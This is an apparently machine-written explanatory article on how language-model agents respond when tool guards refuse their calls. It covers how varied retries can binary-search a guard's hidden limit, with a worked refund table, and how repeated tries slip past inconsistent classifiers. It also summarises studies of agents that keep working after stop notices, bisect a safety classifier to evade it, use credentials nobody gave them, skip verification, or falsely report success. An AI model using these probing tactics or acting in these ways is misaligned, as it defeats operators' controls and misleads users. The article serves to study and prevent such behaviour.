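# Refusals as non-error signals to language-model agents: how retries expose a guard's limits and how to prevent it

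## How a refusal reaches an agent, and how it differs from an error

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a payment system or a file editor and reading their results until its task is complete. Developers often place a guard between an agent and its tools to check each call and allow or refuse it. The guard uses either fixed rules or a classifier, a second model that labels calls acceptable or unacceptable. A refusal means that the guard worked as intended and rejected the action, while an error means that an attempted action failed for a technical reason or because the request was malformed.

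A refusal and an error are easy to confuse because both usually reach the agent as a short text in place of the tool's result. An agent that mistakes a refusal for an error tends to change something in the call and try again. That is sensible after a malformed request, but after a refusal it becomes a series of attempts to get past the guard, even if nobody meant to make any.

### One turn of the loop

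Anthropic describes how an agent works in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on its Claude models. The model receives the user's prompt, the conversation so far and a definition of each available tool. It replies with text, requests for tool calls, or both. The harness, which is the software around the model, runs the requested tools and feeds their results back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call.

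The model can use a tool only by writing a request. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows that the request contains an identifier, the tool's name and the tool's input. The harness returns a tool result with the same identifier and the output, usually as plain text. If the tool failed, the harness sets the result's optional `is_error` flag to true. All new information the model gets about the outside world during a run comes from these results.

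The guard acts after the model has written its request and before the tool runs. According to Anthropic, a call in the Agent SDK can pass through up to six checks. The first is hooks, which are functions the developer writes that can block a call. Deny rules follow, then rules that require someone's confirmation, a general permission mode, allow rules, and finally a callback that lets the application decide. Most of these checks apply fixed rules, but in one permission mode a classifier model reviews shell commands, network requests and similar actions before they run. Because of the order of the checks, a hook that approves a call cannot override a deny rule.

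If one of these checks denies the call, the tool does not run and the model receives a rejection message as the tool result. According to Anthropic, Claude then "typically attempts a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed". The documentation gives no figures for how often it does each.

Suppose a shop runs an agent that issues refunds. A guard refuses any single refund above $340, and nobody has told the agent about this limit. A customer asks for $900 back on a defective order, and the model proposes a refund call for that amount. The guard refuses the call before it reaches the payment system, and the model gets back a line of text. That text largely determines whether the agent treats the result as a refusal or an error.

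*Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial from Amazon Web Services, has the reader build a refund tool and a policy that permits refunds under 1,000 dollars. A test call for 500 dollars should pass and one for 2,000 should not. The policy engine runs at a gateway outside the agent's code, so its decisions are the same however a developer builds the agent. The refund tool's definition has a single field, a whole number for the amount in dollars, with no maximum, so an agent that reads it can't tell that a limit exists.

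AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* explains that the gateway lists a tool if policy would permit at least some calls to it. The gateway checks the actual amount only when a call arrives, so an agent may first discover the limit by exceeding it. The reply to a denied call has the same structure as the reply to a successful one. Its text includes "Tool call not allowed due to policy enforcement", and its error flag, a field from the Model Context Protocol (a shared standard for connecting models to tools), is set to true. An attentive reader can recognize the refusal from the text, but not from the flag alone, since the equivalent flag in Anthropic's example marks a weather service that is down.

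The word "refusal" also has an older use in this field, for a model that declines a user's request, but here it means only a guard's refusal. If the model declines a request in the Agent SDK, the run's final result gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. A denied tool call instead comes back to the model in the middle of a run, and the loop continues. After a denied call the model still has a task to finish, which is why retries follow.

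### A timeout, a malformed date and a refusal

Suppose that the refund call comes back without a refund, and consider what the agent can infer in each of three cases.

If the call timed out, the agent knows only that no answer came. The request may never have arrived, or the payment system may have paid the customer and the confirmation was lost. The agent also doesn't learn whether the shop permits the refund. Repeating a call that only reads data is harmless, but repeating one that moves money may pay the customer twice. *Chapter 10. Idempotency, Retries, Rate Limits, and Rollback Boundaries*, from agent-axiom's online guide to building agents, treats this uncertainty as the worst outcome to be left with and advises against retrying without checking. The system should first look up whether the action took place. Alternatively, each call can carry an idempotency key, an identifier that lets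 the receiving system recognise a duplicate and avoid repeating the action.

A malformed date is a simpler case. Suppose the agent writes the purchase date with the day first, but the tool expects the year first. The call fails because of its format, and the error message often describes the mistake. No money has moved and nobody has objected to the refund, so the agent should correct the date and send the call again.

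A refusal leaves the agent nothing to repair, because the request was well formed and the systems were running. Waiting will not help, since the limit will still be 340 dollars a minute later. Lowering the amount would get the call past the guard, but the refund would no longer be the one the customer asked for, and the agent has no sign that the shop wants its limit worked around in this way. Unless the refusal includes another option, the agent should stop and either report the outcome or escalate, which means passing the decision to someone with authority to approve the refund.

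Failed validation and denied permission are different problems for a model that can rewrite the rejected call. Correcting a malformed date gives the tool what it needs, but changing the amount of a forbidden refund is an attempt to get a different answer from the guard. Ordinary advice on retries does not quite capture this difference. In agent-axiom's decision table, both cases lead to the same next step, which is to stop and surface the problem. That is right for a program that can only resend the same call, because repetition fixes neither problem.

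Software still tends to classify refusals as errors. In Agent Assembly's *Handling allow/deny decisions*, the manual of a toolkit that adds a guard to agents, a denial raises an exception, which is how a program normally signals that something went wrong. The manual tells developers to treat a block as expected behaviour, not a bug. But the exception for a blocked call belongs to the same family as the exception for a broken network connection, and the manual offers a single handler for the whole family as a safe backstop. A program that relies on that handler alone treats the two alike. AWS's *Errors* likewise lists a denial by the policy engine alongside throttled requests, invalid parameters and internal faults. Each entry has its own name, so a program can tell them apart, but the model can do so only if the harness passes that information on. The status number is not always enough, because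 a denial by the policy engine and a caller's lack of permission for the operation share the number 403.

### Where a retry starts

An identical retry is the same call sent again. A varied retry is a call toward the same goal with different arguments, wording or tool. A retry can start in three places, and where it starts largely determines whether it is identical or varied.

The lowest is the network library, the code that carries a request to a remote service. AWS's *Retries* documents a typical design, from a library still in developer preview. The library resends a request after a timeout, a dropped connection, certain server faults or throttling, and makes at most three attempts in all. Before each retry it waits a random time, the upper limit of which doubles with each retry. Each client also has an allowance of 500 tokens. The library deducts 14 for each retry after an ordinary fault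 and stops retrying when the allowance runs out, so that a long outage does not cause a flood of retries. It never retries after a validation or authorization failure, because repeating the same request cannot change the outcome. Google Cloud's *Retry strategy* describes similar behaviour in the library for Google's generative models, with up to four retries in the Python version.

The harness, which sits above the library, may have its own retry rule. LangChain, a framework for building agents, supplies a component that by default repeats a failed tool call twice, after about one second and then about two. The default rule covers every exception that the framework has not classified. If a guard signals refusals with its own exception, as Agent Assembly's does, the rule would seem to cover that exception unless the developer excludes it. The harness would then submit the refused call two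 more times without involving the model. A repeat could succeed by luck if the guard is a classifier whose verdicts vary a little from run to run, but if the guard enforces a fixed limit, the repeats only add two entries to its log.

Retries at these layers also multiply. If a tool reaches its service through a library that makes three attempts, and a harness runs the tool three times, one proposal from the model can lead to nine requests before the model receives an error. If all nine time out, a refund tool without idempotency keys could issue as many as nine payments.

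The last place a retry can happen is in the model's own replanning. Once its retries run out, LangChain's component by default passes the details of the failure to the model so that the model can try to recover. The model reads the text, guesses what went wrong and writes a new call. Anthropic documents this as normal behaviour for Claude, which retries an invalid request, or one with missing parameters, two or three times with corrections before it apologises to the user. These are varied retries, which a developer wants when a parameter is missing.

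Nothing in the loop limits that habit to malformed requests. After the guard refuses a refund of 900 dollars, the model may propose 450, two refunds of 450, or store credit through another tool. The model can also repeat a call unchanged, but it is the only one of the three layers that routinely varies its retries, because the network library and the harness can't choose a new amount. If the guard has a fixed limit, sending 900 again reveals nothing new, but trying different amounts narrows down the limit. If the guard refuses 450 and then allows 300, the limit lies between those two figures, and about ten well-chosen calls are enough to find it to the dollar.

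### What the web's rules cover

Programs received refusals long before language models did. In HTTP, the protocol that browsers and other clients use to request things from servers, every reply has a three-digit status code, and several of these codes distinguish a request turned down for now from one refused outright.

Status 503 means that the server temporarily cannot handle the request. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines status 429, which means that the client has sent too many requests in a given time. Either reply can include a Retry-After header, which specifies how long the client should wait. The paper's example uses 3,600 seconds, or one hour. A client that waits and then resends the identical request is following the server's instruction.

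The HTTP counterpart of a guard's refusal is status 403, which means the server understood the request and will not carry it out. Under the current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding et al., 2022), a client should not automatically repeat such a request with the same credentials. *403 Forbidden*, in MDN's widely used reference for web developers, adds that a client should expect an unmodified repeat of the request to fail in the same way.

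The word "automatically" was added deliberately. An earlier draft told clients not to repeat the request with the same credentials at all. Reschke (2013) brought a proposed change to the HTTP working group because in some legitimate uses of 403, the client changes something elsewhere and then resubmits the request. For instance, a user might have to accept terms of service on another page before the original request is acceptable.

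This rule works well for a program that would otherwise send the same request over and over, and for a person who deals with the obstacle and comes back. An agent that lowers a refund from 900 dollars to 450 fits neither case. It keeps the same credentials and acts without human intervention, but it sends a new request, to which the rule, read plainly, does not apply. The AWS library's reason for not retrying, that the same request cannot have a different outcome, doesn't cover this case either, because a request for 450 dollars is a different request and can have a different outcome.

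This gap did little harm in HTTP because most clients could not compose a new request in response to a refusal. Closing it for agents requires a rule about the goal behind the requests. The calls for 900, 450 and 300 dollars share the goal of getting money back to one customer for one order, but a 403 reply has no standard field that identifies a goal. A guard that judges each call separately has no record of the goal either, so it treats the third attempt like a first.

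## How repeated attempts find a guard's limit

Even if a guard handles every attempt as if it were the first, information about its limit accumulates across its answers. A probe is any call whose outcome, allowed or refused, reveals something about the guard, whatever the caller intended. The refund agent's calls for 900, 450 and 300 dollars were all probes. If the limit is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,000, there are 1,001 possible limits before the first call and only 150 after the third.

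### Halving the range

The refund guard's threshold, the value at which its answer changes from allow to refuse, is 340 dollars. With a single threshold, one answer settles many cases. A guard that refuses 500 dollars would also refuse 501 and 800, so the caller has no need to ask about them. PolicyLayer's *Why AI Agent Policies Must Be Deterministic, Not Probabilistic*, a blog post from a company that sells guards, gives a sample rule of the same shape. It allows a card charge of at most 50,000 cents, and a given amount gets the same answer every time. (The refusal text in that example also states the limit, which makes a search unnecessary.)

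Each answer is either yes or no, so a caller that makes k calls can see at most 2^k different sequences of answers. The caller can identify the limit with certainty only if each possible limit produces a different sequence. For N possible limits, the caller needs log₂ N calls, rounded up to a whole number. Nine calls can distinguish up to 512 limits and ten can distinguish up to 1,024, so 1,001 possible limits take ten calls.

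Binary search achieves this minimum. The caller tracks the highest amount the guard has allowed and the lowest it has refused, and each time asks about the amount halfway between them, rounded down. The caller starts by treating 0 as allowed and 1,001 as refused. If the limit is 340 dollars, the search runs as follows.

| Call | Amount | Answer | Limits still possible | How many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
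| 1 | 500 | refused | 0 to 499 | 500 |
| 2 | 250 | allowed | 250 to 499 | 250 |
| 3 | 375 | refused | 250 to 374 | 125 |
| 4 | 312 | allowed | 312 to 374 | 63 |
| 5 | 343 | refused | 312 to 342 | 31 |
| 6 | 327 | allowed | 327 to 342 | 16 |
| 7 | 335 | allowed | 335 to 342 | 8 |
| 8 | 339 | allowed | 339 to 342 | 4 |
| 9 | 341 | refused | 339 to 340 | 2 |
| 10 | 340 | allowed | 340 | 1 |

The number of calls grows slowly with the number of possible limits. Finding the limit to the cent multiplies the possibilities by about 100 but adds only seven calls. Finding a whole-dollar limit of up to a million dollars takes 20 calls. By comparison, a caller that started at $1,000 and came down one dollar at a time would need 661 calls to reach $340.

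A caller that doesn't know the top of the range can start at one dollar and double the amount until the guard refuses. With the 340-dollar limit, the guard allows 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256, then refuses 512 on the tenth call. The limit must then be between 256 and 511, and the caller can find it in eight more calls, for a total of 18. If the guard refuses an agent's first proposal, the agent can skip the doubling, because the refused amount is already an upper bound.

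### What the search costs

An allowed call normally runs. The guard allows six of the ten calls in the table, for 250, 312, 327, 335, 339 and 340 dollars. If all six run, the search pays out 1,903 dollars, more than twice what the customer asked for, although each payment is within the limit. Refused calls move no money, so the slow descent from 1,000 dollars makes only one payment, of 340 dollars, after 660 refusals.

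A dry run removes this trade-off. Some tools have a validation or preview mode that checks a call and reports the result without carrying it out. If the report includes the guard's verdict, the agent can get all ten answers without making any payments that someone might notice.

A guard can usually judge a call without running the tool. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that applies fixed rules written in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. Its decision depends on the proposed call, a snapshot of the business's records and a history of earlier events, so it can also judge a call that nobody runs. The researchers used this to replay 252 refusals caused by particular argument values, while a program looked for a similar call that the rules would allow. It found one for 88 of them, in a median time of 2 milliseconds.

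That program ran offline on the guard's side, and the agents in the experiments never saw its results, but an agent with the same access to the guard could search just as easily. The program tried only a limited set of changes, each of which had to preserve what the user wanted, so the 88 successes are a minimum.

Running a local copy of a guard can reveal its limit as well as a dry run can. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that a classifier for proposed code changes mistakenly blocked a test version of the model. The model ran the classifier locally and repeatedly divided its own input to find the part that had caused the block, so that it could get around the block. Attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions were rare, appearing in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses that Anthropic monitored.

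Anthropic notes that real attackers usually cannot try as often as its test attackers can, because repeated attempts make detection more likely. The risk of detection deters attackers only if someone watches the refusals. If nobody reads the guard's log, a patient caller can make 660 unsuccessful calls at no more risk than four.

### Guards that err at random

If a guard uses a classifier whose verdicts vary from run to run, a caller can repeat a forbidden call until the guard mistakenly allows it, without learning where the guard's limit is.

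Let q be the miss rate, the probability that the guard allows a call it should refuse. If k tries are independent, the guard refuses all of them with probability (1 − q)^k, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. With a miss rate of 10 percent, that probability is 27 percent after three tries, 65 percent after ten and 88 percent after 20.

Each identical retry gives the guard another chance to err. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found such retries in agents that answer questions by looking up data. When a lookup failed or returned nothing, Gemini-3-Flash often repeated the call with the same arguments. When it planned one step at a time, it repeated at least one call in 30 to 45 percent of tasks on two benchmarks. The tests involved no guard, so they show only that agents sometimes repeat calls.

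The formula overstates how much repetition helps, because real tries are not independent. A classifier usually catches a request because of something in the request, which is still there on the next try. For example, a guard might always miss the same 10 percent of requests and always catch the rest. Its average miss rate is 10 percent, so the formula predicts that 88 percent of requests will pass within 20 tries. Only 10 percent would pass, because a request that is caught once is caught every time.

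Most real cases lie between these extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attempts to solve mathematics problems and to get models to comply with harmful requests. For any single problem or request, the chance of failing every time fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average of this chance across all problems or requests often fell much more slowly, because the easy cases succeed within a few attempts and the average then depends on a small group with a tiny chance of success per attempt.

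*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions placed in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. CAISI tried to make an agent running on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks, with 25 attempts at each. The average success rate rose from 57 percent for one attempt to 80 percent for 25. If each attempt had had an independent 57 percent chance, at least one success in 25 would have been practically certain.

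More recent models show a similar gap at lower rates. According to Anthropic, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time with one attempt and 20 percent with 15. If the attempts had been independent, the 15-attempt rate would have been about 38 percent. For Claude Opus 5, the rate rose from 0.2 to 2 percent, while independent attempts would have raised it to about 3 percent.

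In another of Anthropic's tests, an attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. With the model's extended thinking switched on, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the successes had been spread randomly, about nine scenarios would have had at least one. These tests measured whether a model follows injected instructions, not how often guards miss, but they suggest that a guard's average miss rate poorly predicts what a persistent caller can get past it.

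Random errors also spoil a binary search. If the guard wrongly refuses 250 dollars on the second call, the search tries only lower amounts from then on and settles on 249. With a 10 percent chance of error on each answer, all ten answers are correct only about 35 percent of the time. Repeating each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 75 percent but takes 30 calls. This remedy also works only if the errors are independent.

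### Rules that halving cannot search

Binary search works only if the rule is monotone, which here means that a guard that allows one amount also allows every smaller amount. Many rules are not monotone. For example, one of PolicyLayer's sample rules allows charges only in US dollars and euros. A caller whose charge in pounds is refused learns nothing about any currency except pounds.

Such rules can still leak information, though more slowly. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an attack called multi-probe fingerprinting, in which an attacker works through a list of files or services and notes which ones the guard denies. Each denial reveals little on its own, but together they show what the guard protects. If each of 1,000 files may be protected regardless of the others, mapping them all takes 1,000 calls, compared with ten to find a single threshold among 1,000 amounts.

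Often a refusal does not depend on a value that the agent can adjust. Sankar and colleagues had five language models act as customer-service agents in a benchmark with simulated customers, and their guard stopped 1,702 of the agents' calls. The most common problem, found in 572 of them, was a lack of authority. In many of these cases, the customer had not confirmed the change or the record belonged to someone else. Changing an amount does not supply a missing confirmation, so the search described here applies to only some refusals.

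The guard's answers also need to stay the same during the search. LEANGUARD rules can depend on earlier events. In one of the paper's examples, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget. The guard would allow a further 40 units now, but only 10 after another payment of 30. A cap on a customer's total refunds would disrupt the search in the same way, because each allowed probe would use up part of the remaining amount.

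A caller can also misread a refusal when several rules apply at once. PolicyLayer's sample policy requires each charge to satisfy three rules, which restrict the amount of the charge, the day's total and the currency. If a refusal comes without a reason, the caller may assume the amount was too high and search for that limit, when the charge actually broke one of the other two rules.

Classifiers that judge text are harder to describe this way, since text varies in many ways and has no single number to halve. Their yes-or-no answers still reveal something about the boundary between allowed and refused text. How much a caller can learn depends on how many answers it gets and how consistent they are.

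### Searching without meaning to

An agent can search for a guard's limit without intending to. Suppose the refund guard answers the 900-dollar call with "amount too high". The agent treats this as an error to fix and halves the amount to 450. The guard refuses again, the agent tries 225, and the payment goes through. The customer is still well short of 900 dollars, so the agent checks whether a larger refund would have worked. It tries 337, and the guard allows it. It then tries 393, and the guard refuses.

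Five calls have reduced the 1,001 possible limits to 56. An attacker deliberately searching downwards from 900 dollars could have sent the same amounts in the same order. The guard's log would look the same in both cases, because it records the amounts and the answers but not why the agent chose those amounts.

An agent that is only correcting itself may well stop sooner than an attacker would. The refund agent could have accepted the first allowed amount and told the customer about the shortfall. It would then know only that the limit is between 225 and 449 dollars, but that is enough to defeat a guard that checks each refund separately, because four refunds of 225 dollars make 900. Knowing the exact limit would save just one payment, since 340, 340 and 220 dollars also make 900. With a limit of this kind, the damage can begin with the first amount that passes, long before the agent finds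 the exact limit.

Lowering an amount can also be the right response. In the budget example from Sankar and colleagues, a proposed payment of 70 units becomes 40 if the task allows a smaller amount. A donation might allow this, but a refund for the full price of a defective order does not, so the amounts alone can't show whether the change was acceptable. A search also doesn't imply that the agent's goal was illegitimate. The Opus 5 test version that bisected its input was working toward a goal its user had set, and the block was a mistake, but the model was still looking for a way around a guard that had refused it.

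An attacker can cause the same behaviour deliberately without contacting the guard. Chinaei assumes an attacker who can't change the agent's code, its main instructions or the guard, but who controls some of the material the agent reads. Instructions planted in that material can make the agent try a protected action, observe the denial and then use a later, harmless-looking call to pass on what it learned. In the refund example, a customer's message might tell the agent to try a series of amounts and include the highest successful one in its reply. Chinaei demonstrated this kind of leak in a scenario built for the purpose, so it is unclear how often attackers use it.

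## What agents have been observed to do after a refusal

The refund agent that keeps halving the refund amount until it reaches a limit is an invented case, but several 2026 studies recorded what real agents did when a notice asked them to stop or a guard blocked them. Some agents stopped at once and reported the refusal, while others spent the rest of the run looking for another way to finish the task. None of the studies used a guard with a hidden numerical limit, but they show how persistent agents can be and some factors that affect their persistence.

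### A notice that the agent can ignore

One way to test how an agent responds to a refusal is to ask it to stop while leaving it able to continue. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, did this with the Recuse Signal, a notice that a server sends to any agent that connects to it. The notice starts with a line in a fixed format that software can recognise, containing a version number, an instruction and optional details such as a reason and an audit log identifier. An explanation in ordinary English follows.

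A "deny" instruction means the agent should disconnect and tell its operator, "throttle" means it should slow down, and "warn" is only advice. An agent with valid credentials can ignore all three, much as a web crawler can ignore a site's robots.txt file.

In the main experiment, agents had to connect to a server and report how full its disk was. Five models each received the deny notice in 20 runs. A run counted as a withdrawal if the agent saw the notice and then ran no commands.

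| Model | Year of release | Withdrew after a deny notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 15 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 11 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 0 of 3 |

Llama registered the notice in only 3 of its 20 runs. In the others it mostly produced garbled output and never connected, so its result is weak evidence of whether it would respect a refusal. The other four models withdrew in 66 of 80 runs, or 82.5 percent. Without the notice, the five models completed the task in 98 of 100 runs, so the notice clearly caused the withdrawals.

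Of the three instructions given in the notices, only the clear request to stop changed what the agents did. No agent withdrew in the 176 runs in which it saw a throttle or warn notice. The throttle notice did not measurably reduce the number of commands the agents ran, and no agent passed a warning on to its operator.

A smaller experiment added a sentence to the agent's instructions saying that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o withdrew in all five runs without the sentence but went ahead in four of five with it. GPT-4o-mini still withdrew every time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also withdrew in both of its runs, giving the server's own notice more weight than the claim in its prompt. Munirathinam points out that going ahead may be correct for an agent that really is authorised. But a refund agent whose instructions say it may "resolve any complaint" might treat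 a refusal as something it has permission to work around.

These figures measure whether agents follow a request, which is only part of what happens after a guard's refusal. An agent that disregarded the notice could carry on because the server would have run the command anyway, but an agent that disregards a guard's refusal has to make another call.

### A request to stop in the middle of a task

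Agents often receive a refusal partway through a task. Munirathinam tested this situation by having agents run a server health check that took several commands, and sending a halt notice after the first or second command. The notice told the agent to run no further commands and to report what it had done. It appeared at the end of a command's output in half of the runs and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

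GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini continued after the notice to stop in all 40 runs, running about 2.5 more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the task. The position of the notice affected only whether they mentioned it. No agent mentioned it when it was in the command output. When it was a message, every agent mentioned it, but they tended to finish the health check before reporting that someone had asked them to stop.

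With the notice in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. In the first experiment, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini always withdrew and Gemini did so only about half the time. Operators therefore can't assume that a model will respond to refusals later in a task as it did at the start.

Guards' refusals reach the model as tool output, as did the halt notice that the two OpenAI models overlooked. A refusal may be harder to overlook, though, because it replaces the tool's result, whereas the halt notice came after disk and memory figures that the agent needed. If a guard refuses a refund, an agent checking whether the refund went through has only the refusal to read.

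Munirathinam also tested a harness that searches every tool result for the halt line and ends the run when it finds one. In a simulated task, the harness stopped all 120 runs with a halt notice, across six models, and none of the 60 runs without one. The design guaranteed that the 120 runs would stop, because the model gets no further turn once the line appears, so the experiment mainly confirmed that the software worked.

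When the harness left the decision to the agents, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23 percent). Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of the 28, and the other five models together stopped in only 8 of 100. Claude Sonnet 5, one of those five, is much newer than GPT-4o but stopped in at most 5 of its 20 runs, so the low rate is not limited to older models.

### Blocks that look like ordinary failures

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, studied agents that received unexplained refusals. They tested 12 coding agents built on models current in mid-2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each agent attempted all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, three times at each of three levels of restriction.

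At the strictest level, an agent could reach only 205 listed internet domains and its own vendor's servers, could write to only a few folders, and had no administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about these restrictions. A request to a blocked website returned only a 403 status, and writing to a protected folder produced the operating system's usual read-only disk error.

The agents rarely gave up. On the 82 tasks that the researchers showed were still solvable, the success rate fell from 72.5 percent without restrictions to 65.1 percent at the strictest level, but the share of runs that failed unusually early rose only from 2.4 to 2.7 percent. In about 59 percent of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time, and in about 37 percent it finished with a wrong solution.

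Davidovich and colleagues also counted how often the restrictions blocked an agent. Of the 2,051 runs at the strictest level with complete records, 675 contained at least one blocked action. Agents that hit the network restriction did so an average of 10.5 times per run. The average was 1.4 for actions that needed administrator rights and 1.0 for writes to protected folders. The difference may be because an agent can respond to a blocked website by trying many others, but has few ways to get administrator rights.

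The average of 10.5 counts blocked actions rather than deliberate retries. A single install command may contact several websites, and some download tools retry automatically. Five tasks also produced half of all blocked actions, so many blocked runs had far fewer than 10.5. The count also does not distinguish identical retries from varied ones.

The researchers read 200 runs by GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks under the strictest restrictions. The typical cost of a run had roughly tripled on both tasks, and 97 percent of the time the cause was a workaround. Instead of stopping, the agent abandoned the blocked route and built its tools from source code or found substitute data. The workarounds succeeded as often as the usual method on one task, at 84 percent, but on the other the success rate fell from 90 to 29 percent.

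Many of these workarounds were legitimate, because the policy blocked particular websites but did not forbid the agent from obtaining the software. For example, an agent that couldn't reach CRAN, the main archive for the R programming language, could install the same packages from another archive on the allowed list. For 32 of the tasks, the restrictions broke the benchmark's own solution, and the researchers wrote a new one that complied. An agent that stopped at the first refusal would have failed such tasks without making anything safer.

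On seven other tasks, the restrictions ruled out every solution. An agent can't tell from a 403 status whether a task has a permitted alternative. If it does, persistence can complete the task, but if it doesn't, persistence only uses up time and money. Among the 32 tasks with a new solution, failed runs had 2.7 times as many blocked actions as successful runs. The researchers do not treat this as evidence that the blocks caused the failures.

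In the same study, identical retries got past a refusal. OpenAI screens requests to its models for cybersecurity risk and can cut off a reply. When it did, its Codex harness reconnected and tried again. Of the 43 GPT-5.6 Sol runs that were flagged, 25 resumed and ran to completion, and 23 of those completed the task successfully. The screening stopped some attempts at a task but let identical ones through. All 55 flagged runs by Anthropic's models ended when they were flagged, because nothing retried the request. This screening applies to requests to the model, not to its tool calls, but it shows that a harness can get past an inconsistent guard by repeating a request, without the model proposing anything new.

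### Other credentials and forbidden routes

Some ways around a block require an agent to use access that nobody gave it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two cases adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one, an agent received an authentication error partway through a task. It searched environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. In the other, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran the command again with an option that skipped verification.

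Both cases are varied retries. In the second, the agent changed only one argument, as the refund agent does when it lowers 900 dollars to 450, but the new argument switched off the check. Anthropic attributes such behaviour to agents that are trying to help and take more initiative than the user intended, but does not say how often either case occurred. The first case also shows that an error message can lead to the same problem as a refusal, because the agent may respond to a failed login by looking for someone else's credentials.

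Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, measured how often agents take such opportunities. The tests ran in October 2026 and used Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, and OpenCode, another coding agent, with a DeepSeek model. All three worked in small code repositories with their usual permission prompts turned off. Each repository offered an easy but forbidden option:

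- In one set, the approved web address returned a 403 status. The documentation described an older route that would have completed the job, but marked it "do not use".
- In another, the agent's access token had expired or was for the wrong system. A more powerful token was in a file that the task didn't require, and the documentation described a destructive administrator command.
- In a third, text planted in the material told the agent to send its token to an unapproved address.

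Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 runs behind a gate, a guard with fixed rules that blocked and recorded such requests. All five were among the 30 runs by OpenCode with DeepSeek. Claude Code and Codex made none in their 60 runs. The test can't show whether the difference comes from the DeepSeek model or the OpenCode software.

Four of those five runs contained only one forbidden request, so the agent did not try again after the gate refused it. The fifth contained seven, in which the agent tried four kinds of HTTP request and two credentials, including an administrator token from a backup file. After the first refusals, it also listed the programs running on the machine, one of which was the gate. The gate refused all seven, and the agent reported in its final message that it had been blocked with every credential it tried.

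The set of runs with the older route comes closest to showing what an agent does after a plain refusal. In 44 of the 45 runs, with and without the gate, agents stopped and reported the refusal. OpenCode sent a request to the older route in two runs. The gate blocked one request, and the other went through because that run had no gate. In most runs, agents did not try the older route, a working alternative that the documentation said not to use.

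A written rule may also have affected whether agents used other credentials. In all five runs without a rules file, and in four of five runs with a file that contained no relevant rule, OpenCode used the powerful token it had found. Dhuri then supplied a file that told agents never to use a credential they had not been given for the task. The token did not reach the service in any of those five runs, including the one with seven refused requests. Five runs per condition are too few to establish that the rule caused the change.

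The study also has a flaw that Dhuri discovered after the tests. Agents with no rules file and agents with one were each supposed to run both with and without the gate, but a script error put the gate in all of these runs. The study therefore can't show whether the rules file changes how often agents cross a boundary when nothing stops them. The only runs without a gate used the file with no relevant rule. A forbidden request reached the service in 7 of those 45 runs, and the service itself turned down the requests in three of the 7.

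### Agents that stop trying and claim success

An agent may stop trying after a refusal and still mislead its user. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested an agent running on a small open-weight model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, under several combinations of guards. In one part of the study, 26 of 72 runs included at least one refusal.

In 18 of those 26 runs, the agent next wrote a report. The report had to say "verification complete", even if a guard had just refused to let the agent change a protected file, but this was not a false claim because the task allowed the report as a fallback. In the other eight runs, the agent made no further call four times, took a different action three times and repeated the refused action once. Singh and Srinivasa caution that these counts do not show whether the agent stopped deliberately.

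Retries were more common under a rule that gave the agent no permitted way to finish. This rule refused every shell command and every upload once the agent had tried to read a particular sensitive file. In two runs, the task required the agent to read that file and then upload harmless public information to an approved destination, so the refusals protected nothing. The guard refused ten calls across the two runs, including retries, and the agent ran out of steps in both.

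In four of the 12 runs in a separate experiment, a guard allowed an upload only if its text exactly matched an approved version, and it refused the agent's upload. Each time, without retrying, the agent told the user that the upload had succeeded, although the server had received nothing.

Two of the four uploads contained secret data, so the guard was right to refuse them. The other two contained only approved information but used the characters "\n" where the rule required an actual line break. Correcting the format and retrying would have been the right response to those two refusals. When Singh and Srinivasa changed the guard to accept either format, it allowed both harmless uploads and still refused the two with secrets.

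This experiment shows why a low number of retries doesn't prove that an agent handles refusals well. If the refund agent stops after its first refusal but tells the customer that the 900 dollars is on its way, nobody knows that the shop needs to make a decision. However, the experiment included only four refusals, all given to one small model, so it can't show how common such claims are.

More capable agents can also produce an answer after a block prevents them from doing the work. In one run recorded by Davidovich and colleagues, an agent had to download a set of texts and count their tokens. The download returned a 403 status, and the record contains no later download or count. The agent still submitted the correct count, 79,586, and passed because the benchmark checked only the number. The agent may have memorised the answer from its training data, although the researchers couldn't confirm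 this.

### How common varied retries are

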